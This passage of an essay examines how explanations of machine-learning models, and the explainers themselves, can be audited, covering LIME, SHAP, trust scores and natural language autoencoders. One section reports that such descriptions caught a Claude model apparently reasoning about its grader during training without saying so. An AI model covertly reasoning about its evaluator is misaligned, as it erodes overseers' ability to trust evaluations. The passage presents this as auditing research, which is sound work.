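The regulator sets a limit $\gamma$ on this loss and tries to estimate the share of applicants whose explanations have a loss above it. She can test an explanation only on other applicants who fall within its region. If the region covers 1% of applicants, a sample of 1,000 will contain about ten of them. If it covers one applicant in a million, the sample will almost certainly contain none, and the explanation could be entirely made up without her noticing.

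Let $\lambda$ now be the share of applicants covered by the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the data needed for an accurate audit grows roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$. Their lower bound is

$$n > \frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{\,1 - c_1\epsilon}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the larger of two error tolerances and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. For any auditing method that uses less data than this, there is some black box and explainer for which its estimate is wrong at least a third of the time. They also give a method that works with roughly $1/\epsilon_2^2 + 1/(\lambda\gamma^2\epsilon_1^2)$ cases, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are the two tolerances. If the regions are a tenth as large, the regulator therefore needs about ten times as much data.

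The lower bound holds even if each explanation gives only a range for every feature and a single answer for everyone within those ranges. Simplifying the explainer therefore does not make it easy to verify, because the applicant can fully understand an explanation without being able to tell whether it is true.

The regions can be extremely small when there are many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example in which the data lie on three nested spheres and the black box gives the middle sphere a different class from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear rule for a ball around that point either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data, where $d$ is the number of features. With 20 features, that fraction is about one in 1.2 billion.

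Some audits of explanations could still succeed, because the lower bound concerns the worst case and the spheres are an artificial example. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg note that anchors, which give sufficient conditions for a prediction, can be auditable on tables with few features. Their definition also excludes Shapley values, which don't come with a region. But their conclusion is discouraging for people outside the company, who see only real applicants' decisions and explanations. A regulator who could run the model at will might create her own test cases inside a region, although they would have to resemble real applicants. Even a successful audit would not be enough for trust, because an explanation can match the decisions and still mislead in other ways.

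### When explanations make an audit easier

An auditor can also use explanations to check the model itself. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) studied how many queries explanations save. Their auditor chooses inputs and receives the model's answer and an explanation for each, to find out whether the model is sensitive to a certain feature, meaning that changing this feature alone can change the answer.

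Without explanations, an auditor can test whether a model uses a feature, such as age in a lender's model, by comparing its answers on random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If changing age alters the answer for 1% of pairs, she needs 299 pairs for a 95% chance of finding at least one where the answer changes.

If the model is linear, a single counterfactual explanation is enough to show the relative weights of its features. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the features and checks which side of a threshold it falls on. The boundary is flat, so the shortest path to it meets it at a right angle, and each feature changes in proportion to its weight. Suppose the lender refuses an applicant whose standardized income, debt and age are (−0.5, 1.0, 0.3), and the nearest input that it would accept is (−0.3, 0.6, 0.3). Age hasn't changed, so its weight is zero and the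 model doesn't use it for anyone.

A true anchor can give an auditor no new information. Suppose she knows that a lender approves everyone whose income is above some threshold, and learns that it approves an income of $60,000. The anchor "everyone between $60,000 and $90,000 is approved" tells her nothing new, because it follows from what she already knows. The anchor "everyone between $51,000 and $90,000 is approved" would show her that the threshold is no higher than $51,000. In the worst case, an auditor with anchors needs about as many questions as one without explanations. In experiments with more typical anchors, Yadav and colleagues found that anchors greatly reduced the number of questions needed, by more than half on a dataset about income.

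For decision trees, the explanation was the path of yes-or-no tests that led to the answer. The auditor looks for the feature on that path and, if it isn't there, changes the input to explore another branch. In the worst case, the number of questions grows in proportion to the number of nodes in the tree. The table shows averages over 1,000 runs for three of the trees.

| Dataset | Nodes in the tree | Questions with paths | Questions with random testing |
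|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 552 | 9 | 299 |
| Forest type | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

These savings depend on favourable conditions. The auditor knows that the model is linear or a decision tree, so it is a black box only because its owner keeps the details secret. A neural network's decision boundary can curve, in which case a counterfactual shows its direction at only one point. Yadav and colleagues also assume that the explanations are true, but a company under audit may shape those it supplies.

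If the company answers every question using a model other than its real one, the auditor cannot detect this from the answers, so a trusted third party would have to hold the real model. If the answers are genuine but the explanations may be false, she can check the explanations, but this can take more queries than the explanations save. Estimating an anchor's accuracy to within $\Delta$ takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ cases. If a share $\Delta$ of pairs reveal sensitivity, random testing can detect it with about $1/\Delta$ pairs. With $\Delta = 0.01$, that is roughly 10,000 cases for the anchor check and 100 pairs for random testing. Yadav and colleagues therefore advise an auditor who strongly suspects dishonesty to use random testing instead of anchors.

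### Language models that describe other models

Researchers now use large language models to describe the inner workings of other language models, so the explainer is itself a black box. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes one such method, which OpenAI researchers first automated for the neurons of GPT-2. The method examines the texts on which a neuron is most active and labels the neuron with what they have in common, such as "fever". The label gets a high score if it helps predict how active the neuron will be on other texts.

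As the OpenAI researchers acknowledged, this test cannot distinguish what a neuron responds to from something that occurs alongside it. If every test passage about fever is also about winter illness, the labels "fever" and "winter illness" will have the same score. Telling them apart would take a passage about fever without winter illness, such as one about malaria.

A newer method tests whether a description contains enough information to reconstruct the model's internal state. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, adapt two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, turns the activations at one layer and one position in a text into a few short phrases of English. The second, the reconstructor, turns the phrases back into numbers. Training rewards the verbalizer when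 the reconstructed activations $\hat{h}$ are close to the original ones $h$. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$1 - \frac{\text{mean of } \|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\text{mean of } \|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The scores for three of Anthropic's Claude models were about 0.6 to 0.8.

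Anthropic already uses these descriptions in audits. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that the descriptions helped researchers find cases during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader, though neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned one. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes activations as encoding "Claude's thoughts".

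Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify an internal state without explaining it. Someone with the hospital's records can reconstruct a patient's entire chart from "the patient in bed 12", but that phrase doesn't describe the illness. Similarly, phrases that let the reconstructor recover the activations may still give a false account of what those activations do. The reconstruction score compares lists of numbers and does not test whether any statement in the description is true.

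Some researchers regard intervention as a better test, because its result doesn't depend on the explanation. In one study, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their analysis suggested that the model represented "Texas" as an intermediate step before answering "Austin". When they replaced the internal feature for Texas with one for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". If the analysis had been wrong, the answer probably wouldn't have changed as expected.

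Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some of their descriptions in a similar way. In one case, the verbalizer's output suggested that Claude was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. The line then ended in "mouse" about half the time, which is good evidence that the state affects the choice of word. Šekrst and Geld caution that such experiments don't show whether a state is a belief, a representation of the instructions or just a tendency towards a certain output, since any of these could produce the same result.

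### Do the descriptions contain more than plausible guesses?

A description may be accurate only because the verbalizer could have guessed it from the text. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two methods that predate natural language autoencoders. Patchscopes inserts activations into a copy of the model without training it further, while LIT trains the copy to answer questions about them. The questions concerned facts such as a country's currency. For comparison, Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy the original text without the activations.

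| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral | 61% | 27% | 68% |

On average, neither method was more accurate than reading the text, so these questions cannot show whether a verbalizer reports another model's internal state.

Li and colleagues then trained the target model on facts about invented people, which the verbalizer had never seen. LIT named the right country 72% of the time when the facts matched what a person's name suggested, but only 3% of the time after they shuffled the facts between people. When both the names and the facts were pure fantasy, LIT and Patchscopes got every question wrong, although the target model had learned the answers.

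The reverse experiment paired a verbalizer that had learned about the invented people with a target that had not. A faithful description of the target could not have contained the answers, but LIT gave the right one 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the kind of fact. Some of these may have been lucky guesses, since each kind of fact had at most ten possible answers. The experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to larger ones.

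Predicting how a model will behave is a harder test, and closer to what an auditor needs. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether descriptions help predict how a model's behaviour will change when someone edits the prompt. None of the three tools tested improved on predictions made from the transcript alone, even after Claude Fable 5 optimized their settings overnight. The natural language autoencoder's output explicitly named the cause for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit changed the behaviour. The same kinds of tools did help auditors discover what researchers had trained a model to do in a narrow task, so they may be better at revealing an unusual trait than at explaining ordinary answers.

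There is also some evidence that descriptions of a model's activations contain information the model cannot state when asked. Bazzani and Mossing had the language model Qwen3-8B estimate the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 wordings of the questions, it was more accurate with descriptions of its own activations than with the text. The result does not fully answer the objection of Li and colleagues, because the verbalizer had extra training and may have added knowledge of its own. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so an auditor with a stronger model might not need the descriptions for these questions.

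Further results from Bazzani and Mossing support the distinction between identifying a state and explaining it. As training continued, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period or the technique behind a mathematical answer. This is possibly because training rewards anything that helps rebuild the activations, which could include repeating the original text. The descriptions also contained many false claims. Rewarding true claims briefly at the end of training reduced the false ones, but rewarding them throughout made the descriptions vague.

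One of their tests shows how a behavioural check can stop the regress of black boxes. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. When the model got the last question wrong, another language model read the description of its activations and judged whether the mark had caused the error. This judge is a third black box, but the researchers did not have to trust its verdict, because they could remove the mark and see whether the answer changed. Performance on this test did not improve after the early stages of training.

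Using an unrelated model as the verbalizer might avoid shared mistakes, but it can be much less accurate. When Li and colleagues had Ministral describe the activations of Llama 3, LIT's accuracy was between 0% and 20% on the six kinds of question, compared with 41% to 84% for a copy of Llama 3. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) attributes this kind of advantage to architecture, since a copy uses the same internal coordinates, and does not consider it evidence of introspection. The best verbalizer is therefore also the one most likely to share the model's mistakes, and a trust score computed in the network's own layers has a similar problem. If a medical language model has wrongly learned that a drug is safe in pregnancy, a copy might reveal that an answer depends on this belief, but it has probably learned the same thing and is unlikely to flag it as false.

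## What is learned by explaining the explainer?

Explaining an explainer can mean deriving mathematically what it outputs, testing it on models people already understand, or attaching a reliability figure to each explanation, none of which requires trusting another black box. Researchers have used all three methods to find faults in LIME and SHAP, two of the most widely used explainers.

### Deriving what LIME outputs

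LIME has a version for tables of measurements. To explain a model's output for one patient, it takes these steps:

1. Divide each feature into four ranges, with a quarter of the training examples in each.
2. Create a new example by picking one of the four ranges at random for every feature and drawing a value from inside it. Repeat this thousands of times.
3. Run the black box on every new example.
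4. Replace each value with 1 if it is in the same range as the patient's value, and with 0 otherwise.
5. Give each new example a weight that falls with its distance from the patient.
6. Fit a weighted linear model that predicts the black box's outputs from the ones and zeros. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) calculated what these steps produce when the black box is itself linear, $f(x) = a_1x_1 + \dots + a_dx_d + b$. A linear model is a good test of LIME because its weights $a_j$ already show what each feature does, so LIME's explanation can be compared with them.

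Their analysis draws the new examples from a normal distribution and gives an example $x'$ the weight

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\|x' - x\|^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

where $x$ is the patient and the bandwidth $\nu$ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. As the number of new examples grows, the coefficient of feature $j$ settles at a fixed value. Their formula for it is equivalent to

$$\beta_j = a_j\,(m_{\text{in}} - m_{\text{out}})$$

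where $m_{\text{in}}$ is the weighted average of the feature among new examples in the patient's range and $m_{\text{out}}$ is the weighted average among the others.

The coefficients are therefore proportional to the gradient, which for a linear model is the list of weights $a_j$. If the model ignores a feature, that feature's coefficient is zero apart from sampling noise. In one test, the model had ten features but used only two, with weights of 10 and −10. LIME's coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1 for those two features and about zero for the other eight.

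The two features had equally large effects, but one coefficient was nearly three times the size of the other because the difference in the brackets varies between features and can be zero. When Garreau and von Luxburg lowered the bandwidth from 1 to 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation.

Suppose a hospital's model computes a risk score as 10 × temperature + 10 × pulse, where both features are standardized and normally distributed. The boundaries between the four ranges are −0.67, 0 and 0.67. A patient has a temperature of 1.0, in the top range, and a pulse of 0.5, in the range from 0 to 0.67. The table applies the formula at three bandwidths.

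| Bandwidth | Coefficient of temperature | Average pulse inside the range | Average pulse outside it | Coefficient of pulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 1.3 |
| 0.695 | 9.1 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 7.2 | 0.35 | 0.46 | −1.1 |

At a bandwidth of 0.695, a doctor would conclude that the model ignores the pulse. At 0.5, she would conclude that this patient's pulse lowered the risk score, although the pulse raised it. When the bandwidth is small, the examples outside the range that still have much weight are mostly just above 0.67, so their average pulse is higher than the average inside the range.

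If a feature has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and $m$ is the midpoint of the patient's range, the coefficient vanishes when

$$\nu^2 = \sigma^2\,\frac{x_j - m}{m - \mu}$$

For the pulse, $m$ is 0.337 and the formula gives $\nu^2 = 0.483$, or a bandwidth of 0.695. If the right-hand side is negative, no bandwidth makes the feature vanish.

A smaller coefficient for the pulse is partly reasonable, because the pulse is closer to average. SHAP, which compares a patient with the average, would assign 10 to the temperature and 5 to the pulse. But this difference doesn't justify a coefficient of zero, let alone a negative one.

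Comparing the output of LIME's surrogate with the model's would not reveal the problem. At a bandwidth of 1, the surrogate outputs 15.1 for this patient and the model outputs 15.0, even though the explanation makes temperature look about nine times as important as pulse. The close match is partly luck. Garreau and von Luxburg show that the surrogate's output usually differs from the model's for the case being explained, however many new examples LIME creates.

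A second paper by the same researchers, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), analyses the software's default settings. The default weights depend only on how many features are in a different range from the patient's. For a linear model, the bandwidth then cancels out of the formula, so it can't make the pulse's coefficient vanish. The temperature's coefficient would still be about four times the pulse's. For other models, a coefficient can still vanish at certain bandwidths.

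### Models that divide the inputs into blocks

The default settings cause a different problem for decision trees and other models that divide the inputs into blocks and give every case in a block the same output. Garreau and von Luxburg found that LIME's explanations of such models contain artefacts that can mislead. The explanation depends only on which ranges a case falls into, and the edges of those ranges may not match those of the model's blocks.

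Suppose a tree predicts flu exactly when a patient's temperature is above 39.0 °C, and the top temperature range in the hospital's data starts at 37.8 °C. With a very large bandwidth, a feature's coefficient is the model's average output on new examples inside the patient's range minus its average output on those outside. If 40% of the new examples in the top range are above 39.0 °C, the average output is 0.4 inside the range and 0 outside, so the temperature coefficient for a patient in that range is 0.4.

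Patients at 39.5 °C and 38.2 °C both get this coefficient, although the tree predicts flu only for the first. For the patient at 38.2 °C, LIME would show "temperature above 37.8 °C" as evidence for flu, even though her temperature is the only reason the tree did not predict flu.

The same property makes explanations stable within a range and unstable at its edge. The patient's explanation stays the same if her temperature rises from 37.9 °C to 38.2 °C, but a rise from 37.79 °C to 37.81 °C can change it completely even if the model's output does not change completely.

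Artefacts in LIME's explanations of single trees can carry over to its explanations of random forests. The second paper proves that LIME's explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations, apart from sampling noise. Because a forest averages its trees' predictions, its explanation is the average of theirs. Errors in opposite directions may cancel out, but this is not guaranteed.

Garreau and von Luxburg ask how anyone can trust an explainer on a deep network if it fails on a simple model. This is a good argument for rejecting explainers that fail, but success on a simple model is much weaker evidence that an explainer can be trusted on a neural network, which can behave in ways that no linear model does.

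### SHAP and a regression with known coefficients

Some models used in practice are simple enough to provide a known answer. Chang, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement*, built a regression that predicts whether a patient will die or return to hospital after being sent home or to another facility. They trained it on about 1.2 million hospital stays of patients on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people.

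The model was about as accurate as the black boxes it was compared with. Its AUC (the same measure as the AUROC) for ranking patients by their risk within 30 days was 0.750, compared with 0.741 for XGBoost, a standard black box.

Each coefficient is a log hazard ratio, the logarithm of the factor by which a feature multiplies the patient's immediate risk. In the first week, a stay of less than a day had a coefficient of 0.97, which multiplies the risk by about 2.6. An acute main diagnosis, a recent earlier stay and leaving against medical advice also had large coefficients.

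When Chang and colleagues ran SHAP on this model, the four features with the highest values were groups of treatments and diagnoses from the patients' recent history. They conclude that SHAP's explanation was far from the true one, and they attribute this to correlations between the features.

The comparison doesn't establish this, because coefficients and SHAP values answer different questions. A coefficient shows how much a feature matters for a patient who has it. The SHAP ranking also depends on how common the feature is. If a model is linear and its features are unrelated, a yes-or-no feature with coefficient $\beta$ that is present in a share $p$ of patients has an average absolute SHAP value of

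$$2p(1-p)\,|\beta|$$

Suppose one feature has a coefficient of 1.0 and applies to 1% of patients, while another has a coefficient of 0.2 and applies to half of them. Their average absolute SHAP values are about 0.02 and 0.10. The second feature therefore ranks higher by SHAP value even though the first has the larger coefficient, and neither ranking is wrong.

The time periods also differ, since the coefficients they display are for the first week and the SHAP values concern the risk over 30 days. Chang and colleagues reply that the coefficients for later weeks don't match the SHAP values either, but coefficients and SHAP values still mean different things. SHAP may still have failed on this model. A fairer test would be to calculate the correct SHAP values from the regression formula and compare the software's output with them.

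### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

If an explanation describes how a model uses its features, people should be able to use it to predict the model's outputs. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) turns this idea into a test that needs no simple model.

The test would be worthless if it only checked that the SHAP values reproduce the output for the same patient. If someone swapped the values for sneezing and headache in the earlier flu example, the explanation would be wrong, but the values would still add up to 0.55.

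Selbæk and Hammer instead predict outputs for new cases. For each feature, they sort the training cases by its value, divide them into 20 groups and average the SHAP values in each group. The resulting curve shows, for example, how much a temperature of 39 °C typically adds to the output. To predict the output for a new patient, they read one value per feature off these curves and add the values to a constant. They fit nothing else, so the accuracy of the prediction depends on the explanation.

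They did the same with LIME, this time without dividing the features into ranges, and with two methods that produce curves directly, partial dependence and accumulated local effects (ALE). Partial dependence sets a feature to the same value for everyone and averages the model's outputs. ALE adds up the changes in output over small steps in the feature.

The study covers 13 real datasets and four kinds of black box. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in the black box's outputs that a predictor reproduces on new cases. AUC measures how well the same predictor predicts the real outcomes.

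| Predictor | R² against the black box | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | 1 | 0.917 |
| Interpretable additive model | | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.798 | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.890 |
| Linear model | | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from ALE | 0.713 | 0.870 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.540 | 0.845 |

The interpretable model adds up one curve per feature, like the rebuilt predictors, but learns its curves from the real outcomes. Selbæk and Hammer argue that the results count somewhat against Rudin's advice to use interpretable models, because the black box was the most accurate and its SHAP explanations contained nearly as much information as the interpretable model.

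These figures could also support Rudin. The black box's advantage over the interpretable model, 0.917 against 0.900, comes at least partly from interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. The SHAP curves leave out interactions, so they cannot show the part of the black box that justifies choosing it. For the rest, people could use the interpretable model, which predicted slightly better than the SHAP curves and needs no explainer.

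A small example shows how much an interaction can matter. Suppose a model outputs 1 for patients who have both a fever and low oxygen and 0 for everyone else, and that each sign is present in half of the patients, independently of the other. The best sum of separate effects gives 0.75 to patients with both signs, 0.25 to those with one and −0.25 to those with neither. This sum accounts for only two thirds of the variation in the model's outputs, and no other choice of curves would account for more.

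Selbæk and Hammer prove that partial dependence gives the best possible sum of curves if the features are independent. As this result implies, SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence on artificial data with independent features. SHAP did better on 12 of the 13 real datasets, where features were related. LIME scored low partly because its default settings shrink the coefficients. When Selbæk and Hammer rescaled LIME's curves, its R² rose from 0.540 to 0.762.

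They also caution that an explanation can be informative without being comprehensible. If a method spread its information over 40 features, the rebuilt predictor could score well, but a doctor could not use the explanation. The test also averages over many patients, so a high score does not show that the explanation for a particular patient is right.

### Testing the measures of explanation quality

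Researchers judge explanations by many other measures, which also need checking. Selbæk and Hammer did this by damaging explanations on purpose. They took the curves from an explainer and either added random noise as large as the curve's typical variation or shuffled the values, so that the effect of a high fever might be assigned to a normal temperature. A good measure should rate the original explanation above the damaged one. The table shows how often each measure did.

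| Measure | What it assesses | Prefers the original to the noisy version | Prefers the original to the shuffled version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | whether replacing features changes the output as the explanation implies | 99% | 100% |
| Rebuilt predictor | how well the explanation predicts outputs for new cases | 96% | 99% |
| Max-sensitivity | how much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly | 96% | 96% |
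| Infidelity | how well the explanation predicts the effect of small random changes | 89% | 35% |
| Sparseness | how unevenly the credit is divided | 36% | 29% |
| Complexity | how widely the credit is spread | 33% | 28% |

Sparseness and complexity rated the damaged explanation as better more than half the time, which is worse than guessing. Noise tends to inflate the effect of a few features at random, which makes the explanation look more focused. Infidelity failed on shuffled explanations because it depends mainly on the size of the effects, which shuffling preserves.

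Selbæk and Hammer do not claim that their measure is the best, since its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of faithfulness correlation. Their test may also favour it slightly, because they damaged the same curves that the measure uses to build its predictor. Even if it does, a measure still fails when it scores a shuffled explanation higher than the original.

### Attaching a reliability figure to an explanation

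A doctor who reads one explanation needs to know whether to rely on that one. Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, introduced LEAF, open-source software that attaches several figures to each explanation from LIME or SHAP. It treats the explanation as a linear surrogate $g$ for the black box $f$ and keeps only the $K$ most important features, because people cannot use a long list. It then calculates four measures, all of which are best at 1:

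- Local fidelity is how well the surrogate's predictions agree with the black box's on random inputs near the case.
- Local concordance is $\max(0,\, 1 - |f(x) - g(x)|)$, the agreement on the case itself.
- Reiteration similarity is how much the selected features overlap when the explainer runs repeatedly on the same case. For two runs, it is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. If one run selects fever, oxygen, age and pulse and another selects fever, oxygen, age and weight, the similarity is 3/5.
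- Prescriptivity is whether following the explanation would change the prediction. LEAF changes the case until the surrogate's output is 0.5, the boundary between two classes, and checks how close the black box's output is to 0.5.

For prescriptivity, the shortest way to the surrogate's boundary is to change each feature by

$$h_i = \Big(\tfrac{1}{2} - g(x)\Big)\,\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

where $w_i$ is the feature's weight in the surrogate. The formula printed in the paper divides by $w_i$ instead, which would overshoot the boundary whenever the explanation has more than one feature.

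In one example, a random forest used ten features, mainly personality traits, to predict whether someone often consumes caffeine. Its output for one person was 0.72. Amparore and colleagues ran each explainer 50 times and kept four features.

| | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Local fidelity | 0.762 | 0.375 |
| Local concordance | 0.78 | 0.949 |
| Same features in every run | no | yes |
| Prescriptivity | lower | higher |

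LIME and SHAP also disagreed about which four features mattered most. The measures do not show which was right, partly because some of them favour one method. LIME fits its surrogate to inputs near the case, and local fidelity measures that fit. SHAP values add up exactly to the output when the explanation includes every feature, so local concordance can fall below 1 only because LEAF drops some features.

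SHAP's perfect stability in this example depended on the small number of features. An exact calculation covers every subset of the features, which means 1,024 for ten features and about a billion for 30. By default, the software uses at most $2F + 2^{11}$ subsets, where $F$ is the number of features, so with 30 features it takes a random sample of 2,108. On datasets with more features, SHAP's explanations also varied between runs, and Amparore and colleagues conclude that SHAP is not generally more stable than LIME.

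A stable explanation can still be wrong. An explainer that always named the patient's age would have a reiteration similarity of 1 for every model, even models that ignore age. Low stability is more informative, because if a second run would have given a doctor different reasons, the doctor has little cause to believe the first ones.

Prescriptivity comes closest to testing a claim about the black box. For a fictional 49-year-old smoker, a network predicted a 0.81 risk of heart disease. LEAF changed the three features that SHAP ranked highest, including her blood pressure, which it lowered from 235 to 125.5, and the network's output fell to about 0.49. The explanation correctly showed how to change the prediction, but this does not show that the same changes would lower her actual risk of heart disease.

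Amparore and colleagues found that, on the caffeine data, prescriptivity was high for linear models and poor for neural networks, whichever explainer they used. The explanations were therefore least reliable for neural networks, which are among the models that most need explaining.

### A misleading trust score for explanations

A reliability score can itself mislead. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "Trust Score" that rates explanations, unlike the 2018 score, which rates predictions. It is the average of a robustness score, which measures how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, and a fidelity score, which measures whether the features named in the explanation matter to the model.

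Ralinirina and colleagues tested it on models that predict levels of malnutrition in Madagascar. Three of the models had an AUC above 0.99. For one of them, SHAP assigned a value of zero to all 83 features in some cases, which does not explain the predictions. They conclude that near-perfect accuracy does not guarantee useful explanations.

The conclusion is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The dataset has 253 records, with only three in one of its four classes, and the audit covered 30 cases. Ralinirina and colleagues attribute the zero SHAP values to the model's near-certain predictions. But SHAP values sum to the difference between the case's output and the average output, so they can all be zero only if the two outputs are equal, however confident the prediction is. The zeros may instead come from explaining an output that hardly varies, or from a fault in the software.

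The fidelity formula has a more serious problem. Ralinirina and colleagues replace the $k$ most important features with their averages and compute

$$F_k = 1 - \frac{|f(x) - f(x \text{ without the top } k \text{ features})|}{|f(x)|}$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. They write that a value near 1 means the features matter, but the formula gives the opposite. If the output falls from 0.9 to 0.1 without the top three features, the score is only 0.11. If an explanation names three irrelevant features, the output stays at 0.9 and the score is 1.

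The robustness score is also too high for empty explanations. To avoid dividing by zero, the method adds the same tiny number to every feature's value. Two explanations of all zeros then count as identical and get a perfect score. A hospital that chose its explainer by this trust score could therefore pick one that gives no information.

### Certifying where an explanation holds

A certified region shows how far an explanation applies beyond the case it was made for. It is a range of inputs around that case within which the explanation agrees with the model at a stated rate. Anyone who can run the model can certify a region without understanding how the model or the explainer works.

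Suppose a surrogate predicts flu when a patient's temperature is above 38 °C. The hospital draws a box around one patient, for example all temperatures within 1 °C of hers and all ages within five years of hers. It creates 299 random inputs in the box and compares the surrogate's predictions with the model's. If the predictions agree on every input, the hospital can be 95% confident that the surrogate and the model disagree on less than 1% of the box.

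The hospital would normally look for the largest box that passes, but each additional test gives a box another chance to pass by luck. If the hospital tries ten sizes and wants to be 95% confident in the result overall, it can require 99.5% confidence for each, which takes 528 inputs per box. Someone who can run the model at will can easily test that many. A regulator who sees only real applicants, as in the audits discussed earlier, may not have any who fall within the box.

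A certified region has two weaknesses. The 1% applies to random inputs, many of which may be combinations that no real patient has. A region can also be too small to test the explanation's reasons. If the model predicts flu everywhere in the region, any surrogate that does the same will pass, whether it attributes the prediction to temperature or age.

### Where the questioning can stop

People can question the formula behind every reliability figure, and the reversed fidelity score shows why they should. The questioning doesn't have to go on forever, because they can settle some questions without relying on another tool they can't inspect.

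The chain of explaining each explainer can stop at a proof. Anyone with the training can check the algebra that gives LIME's coefficients for a linear model, and no later experiment will overturn it. But the proof applies only where its assumptions hold. It doesn't cover a hospital that uses LIME on a neural network with several hundred new examples, because the network isn't linear and the examples are too few.

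Checking an explainer against a known answer can settle some questions with much less work. While writing their code, Selbæk and Hammer noticed that LIME's software stores two versions of the coefficients for models that predict a number, and that the more obvious one to use has the wrong signs. An explanation based on that version would show a fever as lowering the predicted risk when it had raised it. To rule out this fault, though not others, they now run LIME on a model whose output is certain to rise with one feature and check that the feature's coefficient is positive. If it is negative, something is wrong, regardless of any quality measure.

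A hospital can measure the error rate of an explainer that is too complex for a proof. It first has to decide what each explanation predicts, for example that the risk score will fall if the feature with the most credit is set to its average. It can then make that change for 200 randomly chosen patients and run the model again. If the score falls for 170 of them, the explainer was wrong for 15%, and the true rate for similar patients is probably between 10% and 20%. The hospital would need to repeat the measurement whenever it retrained the model or began to treat a different kind of patient.
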